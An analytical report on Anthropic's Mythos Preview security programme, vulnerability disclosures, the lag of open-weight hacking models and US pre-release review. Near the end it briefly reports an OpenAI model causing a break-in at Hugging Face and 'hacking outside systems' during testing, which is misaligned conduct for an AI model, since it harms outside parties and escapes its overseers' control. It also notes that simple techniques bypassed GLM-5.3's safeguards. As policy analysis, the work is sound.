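The method showed no effect for the pretend launch in April 2025, when nothing happened. If it had, it would probably have been picking up some lasting difference between American and Chinese firms. The result also doesn't depend on any one company, since leaving out any single partner still gives a rise of between about 100% and 140%. Thirteen firms is a small group for these statistics, but several tests designed for small groups also suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation.

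The extra flaws included serious ones. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which could do more damage than the typical flaw, rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. Disclosures of flaws that require an understanding of what a program is supposed to do rose about as much as disclosures of those that a crash can confirm. The firms do not seem to have been clearing out old reports, because the typical time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change.

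### How much of the rise came from Mythos?

The 40% and 63% estimates near the bottom of the table are important because they come closer to isolating the effect of Mythos Preview. The 120% estimate may partly measure the value of having any good American AI, because the Chinese firms used for comparison lacked every Anthropic model, including Opus 4.6, which anyone else could buy from February. The 63% estimate is probably somewhat too low, because Mosk's adjustment attributes the whole of March to Opus 4.6, although some partners were already using Mythos Preview that month. The 40% estimate covers only the first two months after the launch, when the effect measured against Chinese firms was also smaller than it later became.

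Anthropic chose some of the world's largest and richest software companies as partners. They might have pulled ahead in 2026 without its help, for instance by adopting other AI tools faster. Mosk finds no clear sign of this in the months before March, but a company can change course at any time, and a new model is a good occasion to start a big security review.

Spending also rose along with ability, and Epoch AI acknowledged that this could explain some of the rise in its own count of serious vulnerabilities, which was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mosk has a comparison group, which Epoch AI's count lacks, but he cannot separate the two causes either, because the partners received the model and the credits together. The case for giving defenders the best model first is strong if the model's skill made the difference. If the money did, a government or foundation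 could get much of the benefit by paying for searches with models already on sale.

Records of who found each flaw give some support to the second possibility. The average partner's monthly disclosures rose by roughly 86, from 29 to 116. About 28 of that increase came from the partners' own security teams, whose finds rose eightfold, and about 36 came from outsiders. The finders of the rest are unknown. Most of the outside increase came from people with no credited finds in 2024, who had no access to Mythos Preview as far as Mosk can tell. They may well have used ordinary AI models.

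China's disclosure rules could also have skewed the comparison. Firms there must report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. If the authorities had tightened these rules in April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and the partners would have looked better by comparison. Mosk instead finds that Chinese firms published more of their own vulnerabilities after the launch, 62 a month, up from 46, and that the share published by independent bodies hardly changed. He cannot rule out that the authorities kept some flaws out of every public database, but nothing suggests that they began doing so that spring.

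These doubts are more about how large the effect is than whether it exists. Access to Mythos Preview, together with the money that came with it, very probably led the partners to disclose more flaws. The "more than doubled" figure is correct for the comparison with Chinese firms, but it overstates what the model itself added for a company that already had good AI tools.

### Did the partners keep up with repairs?

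A flood of new findings could have slowed the partners' fixes for other flaws. Mosk checks this with flaws reported to the partners by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers. The partners fixed these about as quickly as before, relative to other makers, and he can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The teams behind Linux distributions, the packaged versions of Linux that people install, still typically took one day to ship a fix for a partner's published flaw.

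This is reassuring about the flaws that were made public, but most unrepaired flaws aren't. Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, while Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. The two figures cover different organisations, so the gap between them doesn't measure the partners' backlog, but it is large enough that many of the flaws they found had probably not yet been fixed.

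No one in the study observed whether customers installed the patches. Glasswing's protection of outsiders depends on this last step, which often takes organisations weeks.

### Did attackers have less to exploit?

Mosk's most striking finding is a relative drop in attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. Afterward, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. The share that attackers were already exploiting as zero-days at publication fell by roughly 70% relative to Chinese firms and by roughly 60% relative to large firms from other countries.

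The share of published flaws that attackers exploited fell because the partners published many more flaws. The number exploited did not measurably change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that firms publish 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14, or 1.4%. The firms then use AI to find and publish another 1,800 flaws that no attacker knew about. If attackers exploit the same 14, the share falls to 0.5% even though no attacks have been prevented.

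Some of the fall in the zero-day share was almost automatic, because thousands of flaws found by scanning were added to the record. Companies often learn of a zero-day because someone caught an attacker using it, whereas flaws found by scanning usually haven't been seen in an attack.

The fall in the share is also less certain than the headline result suggests, and Mosk himself calls it "suggestive rather than established". Compared with Chinese firms, the fall is statistically significant over one month but not over three. Compared with large non-Chinese firms, it is significant over three months but not over one. Investigators typically notice attacks on Chinese products months later than attacks on the partners' products, which leaves very few Chinese cases to compare. In the main period, attackers had exploited eight vulnerabilities in Chinese products within three months of publication,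 compared with 59 in the partners' products.

If defenders are getting to flaws first, the number of zero-day attacks should eventually fall too. It may be too early to see this, because attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the launch, and the partners as a group have only about four a month. The estimate for all flaws exploited within three months is compatible with anything from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%. The study is therefore poor evidence about whether Glasswing prevented attacks.

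The study is somewhat reassuring for people who feared that publishing more flaws would help attackers. It found no sign of a matching surge in attacks, even though a standard scoring system rated the new flaws as just as likely to attract attackers as the old ones. Still, the number of partners' flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds. Attackers did not use most of this code in the first few months, but they can still use it against anyone who has not updated.

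VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much less favourable reading of similar evidence. The security firm traced 442 published CVEs to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the paper, takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But a successful defensive programme would produce the same result, since its purpose is to fix flaws before attackers use them. The number is also too small to prove much. Attackers use about 1% of all recent vulnerabilities within three months, which would be only about four of 442 ordinary ones.

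### What happened to outside researchers

Large software companies pay outside researchers who report flaws in their products, usually through programmes called bug bounties. These researchers did not build Mythos Preview and could not use it, but they suddenly had to compete with companies that could. They generally earn nothing for a flaw that a company's own staff find first. The effect on their work is therefore a capability externality, separate from any effect on attacks.

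Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who were credited with finding flaws in 2024. After adjusting for earlier output, he found that those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch than researchers with no such history. They also reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. They were as likely as before to report something in any given month, so they seem to have switched to other companies' code rather than quit.

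The change was small for most individuals. The 981 researchers who had done more than half of their work on partners' code were each credited with about one fewer flaw there every two years, on average. The drop is small because even active researchers are seldom credited with a flaw. Some of the decline may have started earlier. People selected for a good year in 2024 would tend to find fewer flaws later, and Mosk's monthly figures drift downwards during 2025.

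Despite the 57% figure, outside reports to the partners roughly tripled overall, mainly because of the newcomers mentioned above. The established specialists may therefore have lost ground to other outsiders with AI tools as well as to the companies' own teams, but the study does not separate these two effects.

Experienced researchers now spend more time on code that Mythos Preview had not searched. This helps people who use other companies' software, and it may be the most direct way Glasswing protects them. The researchers may have lost income as a result. Mosk measures their credited finds, not their income, but notes that changes in bounty prices suggest the work now pays less. Nobody compensated them, and security would suffer if many of them eventually left the field.

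Users of Chinese products benefited least. A few researchers examined Chinese code, but the firms that make it could not use the model, and their exclusion later became a diplomatic issue. Tenda and TOTOLINK, two of the Chinese firms with the most disclosed vulnerabilities, make home routers, whose owners had no say in who got access to the model.

### The repair backlog in open-source software

The partners can at least pay people to fix their own code. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, and here repairs have fallen far behind. The May figures below come from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* (2026), the September ones from Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and the latest from Anthropic's public dashboard:

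| Anthropic's open-source scans | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of possible flaws | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6% | – | 12% |

At launch, Anthropic said that makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. The comparable figure is 1.7%, because the 12% counts only flaws Anthropic had reported. A change in counting also raised the 12% slightly. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that in November the company stopped counting reports that duplicated its other findings, which reduced the total number of reports.

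The maintainers aren't to blame for all of this, since they don't know about most of the findings. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 findings and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had reported just 1,862 of those to maintainers, plus another 3,225 that the firms had not reviewed. That left about 28,000 possible flaws that nobody outside Anthropic had checked or heard about, and more than 4,000 confirmed ones that had not reached a maintainer through this process. Some of the confirmed flaws are already known or not worth fixing, but Anthropic says it is holding back many real ones because it lacks the capacity to report them.

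Companies with paid staff have patched flaws much faster. In May, Anthropic reported that customers had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, a scanning product that then used Opus 4.7, a generally available model. That was over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code and not having to wait for volunteers. This is plausible, and it suggests that paying maintainers for their time might now protect more people than a better model for finding flaws would.

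Garrity thinks even 629 is too high, because Anthropic's more detailed public ledger marked only 217 findings as fixed. Anthropic should explain the difference. But his own search found 442 published CVEs, and makers usually publish a CVE together with a fix, so the ledger is probably incomplete. He also misread the ledger's "duplicates", about 1,700 of them, as flaws that other people had found while Anthropic delayed reporting them. Anthropic uses the word for repeats of its own findings. His September article has better evidence for the same worry, with 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

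His comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Of the flaws with both ratings available in September, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. In April, professional reviewers had agreed with Mythos Preview's exact rating in 89% of cases, but that sample was smaller and the reviewers did not maintain the code. Counts of "serious" flaws that rely on the model's own ratings, including some of Anthropic's early ones, are therefore probably too high.

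Anthropic has tried to shorten the queue by letting open-source projects receive scan results immediately, without having its own staff check them first. Projects have been able to sign up for these free scans since 8 October, and Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) presents the service as a response to the company's shortage of human reviewers. Maintainers who sign up must check the results themselves, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service suits projects that already keep up with serious reports. Curl, the data-transfer tool, shows what this checking can involve. VulnCheck writes that, of 34 published reports, curl's maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. A less thoroughly audited project would probably get more useful reports,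 but it might also have fewer people to read them.

Anthropic also plans to give maintainers less time for repairs. Its disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws is due to fall from the usual 90 days to 30 in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are about to find the same flaws, and Anthropic said in May that the serious flaws maintainers had fixed took two weeks on average. But that average leaves out the flaws they hadn't fixed yet. If a project has a two-month queue and Anthropic publishes on schedule, attackers will get the details a month before users get a patch.

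## How long does a head start last?

A developer that withholds a model can only delay the day when attackers get an equally capable one. In June 2026, two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, in late August, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights (the trained parameters that make up a model) of GLM-5.3, which by Anthropic's account was the first comparable model that attackers could download. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's study of the model, that "those models have now arrived".

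### What ends a head start

Rival developers are usually the first to catch up. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 within weeks of the Mythos Preview announcement. A rival model with safeguards shortens the head start but doesn't end it, because an attacker still has to get past those safeguards. The head start ends for everyone once a rival publishes its model's weights.

Rivals can speed up their work through distillation, which means training a model on a better one's answers. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, quotes a White House memorandum from April saying that distilled copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic thinks this was no longer reliably true by then, and gives the hacking ability of an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.1, as a counterexample. Either way, withholding a model should slow imitation a little, since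 nobody can collect answers from a model they can't use.

If someone stole the model, the head start would end immediately, possibly without the defenders finding out. A hostile state could also secretly build its own model. Public comparisons between models therefore show when ordinary criminals could have caught up, but not when the best-equipped attackers did.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In between, the AI Security Institute tested it together with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body. CAISI (2026), as the American centre is known, published the results on 23 July:

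| Test | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on *ExploitBench* | 24% | 32% | Well above both |
| Flaws on which the model could run an attacker's own code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | About 20 |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | – | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The zeros for running the attacker's own code matter most, because that is the most severe outcome in the test. Kimi K3 scored 32% by getting partway there many times. Its one success in ten on the simulated networks is weaker evidence, because the true success rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 45%. But Kimi K3 is also far behind in average number of steps, so the gap on those networks is probably real.

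As in the institute's other tests, the closed models ran with their safeguards off. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The table therefore compares what the models can do. In July, an ordinary criminal would have had to choose between Kimi K3, which was weaker but would help, and a stronger closed model that often refused.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the gap between open and closed models is "real but narrowing". They caution that Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is less certain than the other models' ratings because it is based only on *ExploitBench*.

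### Later open-weight models

GLM-5.3 followed in August. It scored 54.4% on *ExploitBench*, against 78% for Claude Mythos 5, and was about as good at finding flaws, according to Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only two months earlier. The company's description of the new model, *GLM-5.3*, says both versions use the same base model, so the entire gain came from further training. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 on security tasks, but said its hacking ability still grew "faster than we expected". A developer can evidently catch up a long way in two months without the expense of training a new model from scratch.

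Results from outside tests are more modest. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests* (2026). This was the firm's best result for an open model, but it was still behind the leading closed models.

By the end of the year, an open model had reached the level of Mythos 5. The AI Security Institute compared Mythos 5 with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, on three new networks with better security than its older ones. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking* (Martin, 2026) gives some of the scores. On one network, Kimi completed 3 of 10 attacks and Mythos 5 completed 2. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. These differences are far too small to show that Kimi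 is better, but the results make a large advantage for Mythos 5 unlikely. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42.

### Cheaper models

An attacker doesn't need the best model if a cheap one is good enough. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes August research by the security company XBOW on models such as GLM-5.2, Grok 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. By August, mid-priced models could mostly complete the moderately complex tasks they had struggled with six months earlier. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, said it mattered more that these models had become good enough to be useful than that they were catching up with the best. Because they cost less, users can also run them for longer, which sometimes lets them overtake a more expensive model.

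The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimates that one long attempt on The Last Ones cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. If a cheap model had a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt, it would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in 71 attempts.

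Real attempts are less independent than that. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5 on the institute's short puzzles, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was already behind the best ones when it came out. If a model always gets stuck at the same step, repeating the attack 71 times won't get it any further, and each attempt gives the victim another chance to notice. Low prices help attackers most with tasks that the cheap model can already do occasionally.

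### How far behind are open models?

Published estimates of the lag range from three to ten months, largely because they measure different things. In June, Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations cited estimates that China's leading models were roughly three to eight months behind the best American ones. That range covers both open and closed Chinese models and is not specific to hacking.

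The AI Security Institute's July estimate addresses the question much more directly. It measures how old a closed model is when a new open model matches it at hacking. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6, released in February, on the short puzzles. On simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released in November. The lag is therefore four to seven months. The institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

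CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also rated the model's hacking ability as equal to Opus 4.6's, but its general ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. By those comparisons, the model lagged by about four months in hacking and six in general ability. Epoch AI found the opposite pattern. GLM-5.3 trailed by more on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests, which Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, than open models did on general ability in *Open-weight models*, a collection of Epoch AI's research.

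The measured lag also depends on whether the test is public. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that draws on 17 sets of tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so public tests probably understate the lag.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026 | Leading Chinese models against leading American ones | 3–8 |
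| AI Security Institute, 2025 models | Hacking, open against closed | 6–10 |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, open against closed | 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| LessWrong post | General ability, public tests | 4–6 |
| LessWrong post | General ability, private tests | 8–10 |

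Epoch AI's October figure of six or seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with the best public models of January or February, which were still much worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits. That conflicts with Anthropic's claim that models like Mythos Preview had arrived by September. Anthropic may have judged GLM-5.3 by its best results, while an index averages over many tests. If Anthropic is right, Mythos Preview's head start over open models lasted a little under five months. If Epoch AI is right, it lasted longer, but no more than about seven months, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched the stronger Mythos 5 by November.

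The AI Security Institute said in December that the lag between closed and open models had broadly held since July. The gap no longer seems to be narrowing, at least for now, but a constant lag is not very reassuring while both kinds of model keep improving. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September, so if the lag stays at four to seven months, an open model will match it between January and April 2027. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open models to reach the level of today's best closed ones in 2027.

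### What a few months are worth

In a hypothetical example, a restricted model finds 1,200 serious flaws in widely used software, and the software's makers fix 100 a month. Attackers then get an equally good model, which can find the flaws that haven't been fixed.

| Attackers catch up after | Fixed | Not fixed | Still exposed if half of users have installed the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 400 | 800 | 1,000 |
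| 10 months | 1,000 | 200 | 700 |

In the last column, a fixed flaw counts as half a flaw because half of the users still have it. After four months, there are 800 unfixed flaws plus the equivalent of 200 more, for a total of 1,000. Six extra months allow 600 more fixes, which lowers that total by 300.

In this model, each month of delay removes the equivalent of 50 flaws, which is the number fixed per month multiplied by the share of users who install the fixes. By fixing flaws twice as fast, the makers could achieve in four months what would otherwise take eight. Persuading users to install updates would help even more. If 90% of users had installed the fixes after ten months, the equivalent of 300 flaws would remain instead of 700, a bigger improvement than the six extra months bring.

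The example probably understates the risk to users who don't update, because it assumes that a flaw on their machines is no more dangerous after a fix is published than before. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) took Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users and gave them to GLM-5.3. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each.

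On the other hand, the example assumes that attackers find all the remaining flaws as soon as they get the model. They would need time and money to search, and many would stop after finding one flaw they could use. Makers also tend to fix the worst flaws first, so the first 400 fixes should prevent more harm than the next 400.

### Is withholding futile?

One objection to withholding a model is that others will soon have the same ability anyway. In the example, this is a good reason to lift restrictions once attackers catch up, because the restrictions then mostly keep out defenders. But it is a poor reason never to impose them, because the 400 flaws that the makers fixed in the first four months stay fixed.

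Z.ai makes a stronger case for openness, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed developers shouldn't control them. Suppose that general release would raise repairs from 100 a month to 150, whether it came on the first day or after four months of restricted access. Releasing the model on the first day would let the makers finish in eight months instead of a little over nine, but attackers would have the model throughout.

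If a flaw that stays open to attackers for one month counts as one flaw-month, immediate release leads to 4,800 flaw-months and the four-month restriction to about 2,100. This count ignores users who don't install the fixes, but it shows that faster repair must offset a lot of extra exposure if attackers can start on the first day.

A short delay helps only if somebody uses it to fix flaws, though. If the makers fix nothing, all 1,200 flaws remain, whether the delay lasts four months or ten. Open-source projects are close to this, since by early November they had patched fewer than 2% of the possible flaws Anthropic had found. Companies with paid staff have done much better, so the same head start may have helped Firefox users a great deal but done little for people who depend on a neglected component.

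Another objection is that attackers wouldn't have done much with the model. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. He expected more attacks, but thought they would speed up an existing trend rather than create a new kind of danger. His main evidence was that little seemed to have changed in the month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

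A rush of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it. He thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software. He also points out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. The Firefox attacks, for instance, would still have required someone to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it.

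That point is sound, and many predictions of disaster left it out. But a calm September is weak evidence about what would have happened in April. By September the makers of the most widely used software had been fixing flaws for almost five months, and GLM-5.3 may have been less capable than Mythos Preview. If the head start worked, we would expect the quiet that followed. Black October doesn't settle the matter either, because a disclosure often means that a defender found the flaw first.

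### What a developer cannot undo

A company that runs its model on its own computers can correct a mistake by closing an attacker's account, retraining a detector that misses too much or taking the model offline. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of this for downloaded copies. The AI Security Institute notes that people can remove the safeguards, pass copies on and run them on private machines where nobody can monitor them. Refusal training is the only protection that comes with the download, and it is often easy to reverse.

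Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but a user who runs a private copy can leave those systems out. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while none of them worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, though the British and American governments also found that safeguards barely hindered their tests of other open models.

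Two weeks also leaves very little time for repairs. At the rate in the invented example, makers would fix 50 of the 1,200 flaws, and half of the users would still lack those fixes when the weights were released.

Testing can affect the decision to release a model's weights only if it happens before they are published. The two governments published their results on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, which left hardly any time to act on the findings. Moonshot later released the weights. Even a careful early test may miss something, because users often find better ways to run a model months after its release. The developer can respond by tightening access if the model is closed, but can only warn people if the weights are public.

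The permanence of open models also helps defenders. Nobody can withdraw an open model from a hospital that relies on it, or change how the model behaves without the hospital's consent. Hugging Face had the same independence when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in.

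## What review does the United States ask for before release?

The US government invites American developers to voluntarily let it test their most capable models before anyone outside the company can use them. The tests cover hacking ability, and the score at which a model qualifies is secret. Six companies have also promised the White House to hire outside auditors to check their safety controls. No federal law requires developers to get approval before a release, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market temporarily.

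### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. At the start of his term he had revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* argues that the new order rests on the same idea, that the government should see powerful models before the public does. The new review is only about hacking, though. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out four steps:

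1. Several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), develop a classified test of hacking ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
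4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model next, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when those partners get the model. The order sets no minimum time between then and the public release, so the partners might have months to repair their systems or only a day.

The NSA may also benefit from testing these models. Anyone who tests such a model for a month will probably find unknown software flaws with it, and the NSA has a reason to keep some of them secret because it spies on other countries. The order calls for limits on how the government may use the models but leaves the details to a separate framework.

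An earlier draft of the executive order gave the government up to 90 days to review a model before release. Some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because of worries about American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The review window then shrank to 30 days.

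The difference between a 90-day and a 30-day delay is large compared with the lead closed models have over open ones. In July, the AI Security Institute estimated that lead at four to seven months for hacking. A 90-day delay would use up between two fifths and three quarters of it, and a 30-day delay between a seventh and a quarter. This assumes that foreign developers keep working at the same speed, but a delay would also slow those who copy American models.

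The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws by early July, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, the federal cyber defence agency. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws so that members don't duplicate work, confirms which findings are real, and helps decide which flaws to repair first. Maintainers badly need this help with their backlog, but the order provides no money for repairs. It directs officials to look for grants that could go to people developing AI to detect flaws, although detection is already the fastest part of the work.

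The order does not require developers to pay for harm their models cause to outsiders. The attorney general must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, so attackers may be punished if the police can catch them. Officials must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. That could help some of those most exposed to attacks, but it does not change what a developer gains or loses from a release.

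The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence, permit or approval for releasing a model. Congress could still create such a requirement. The clause also did not stop the Commerce Department from using its existing export powers about ten days later.

### The request to limit GPT-5.6 Sol

In late June, before the new procedure was in place, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American company before a launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

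OpenAI confirmed the request in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, published on 26 June 2026. OpenAI's own tests placed the model below the Critical threshold. The model had found flaws in the browsers Chromium and Firefox but had not built a complete working attack on either without help. OpenAI's rules would therefore have allowed the company to sell the model with strong safeguards, but the government wanted limits on it.

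Accounts differ on how much say officials had over who got the model. Axios's source called the partners government-approved, while OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government they were taking part. OpenAI also objected to making this kind of process permanent, arguing that it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users. This is a fair complaint, but the restriction lasted only 13 days. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions, and the limited release became a general one on 9 July.

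Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that no government permission to release a model "is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. That accurately describes the June order. But the government had just forced a competitor's best models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing to cooperate would hurt its business. Fear of the same treatment can't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, though, because the company had been discussing the release with officials since before that happened.

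The review did not affect the break-in at Hugging Face, which began the day after the general release. The break-in happened during one of OpenAI's own tests, and a model the company never meant to release caused most of the damage.

### What was in place after 1 August

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. Two days later a White House official said they had finished on time, but the administration would not publish the result, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. When officials presented the final version to companies, they did not let anyone photograph or scan it, so the companies have had to work largely from memory. The companies at the meeting nevertheless agreed to it, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports.

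Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings and spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities that poses a risk to national security, but it does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it and logs their access. Officials from several agencies take part and have encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they plan to release, which makes sense because an early version can be much weaker than the finished product.

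In September companies were still unsure which models counted as covered. One source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling developers "you know what I mean" (*Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank, takes the term to mean general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones available today. On that reading, the bar rises as models improve, so a model as dangerous as one that officials reviewed in August could fall below it by December.

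The June order classifies the test and the threshold but not the framework. There is a good case for keeping the test secret, because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. That reason does not apply to the rest of the framework, such as who the trusted partners are or what officials do when a model passes the threshold.

The framework leaves out open models, for which a review before release would be most useful because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. An American company that planned to publish its model's weights would not be covered, however well the model could hack. Including open models would have done little about GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, though, since their Chinese developers had no evident reason to volunteer for review.

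The administration does not appear to have published a list of the models it has reviewed under the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether any developer has given the government the full 30 days, or whether a review has delayed a release or led to better safeguards. GPT-5.6 is the clearest public example of government testing that affected a launch, but it predates the framework. The final framework also has no process for companies to report publicly on harm a model does before release, though officials finished it less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

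### The Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, for which SpaceX appears in later announcements. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

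- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber risks, and makes sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees repairs.

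The Accord fills part of the gap left by the June order because it covers training, before a company has a finished model to submit. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs up to two months before the Hugging Face break-in, and a separate team with a duty to follow up might have acted on them.

It might also have had no effect. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Under the Accord, such warnings should also reach the board, which helps if the directors are willing to overrule the executives.

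Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. It says some of its measures might eventually become law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

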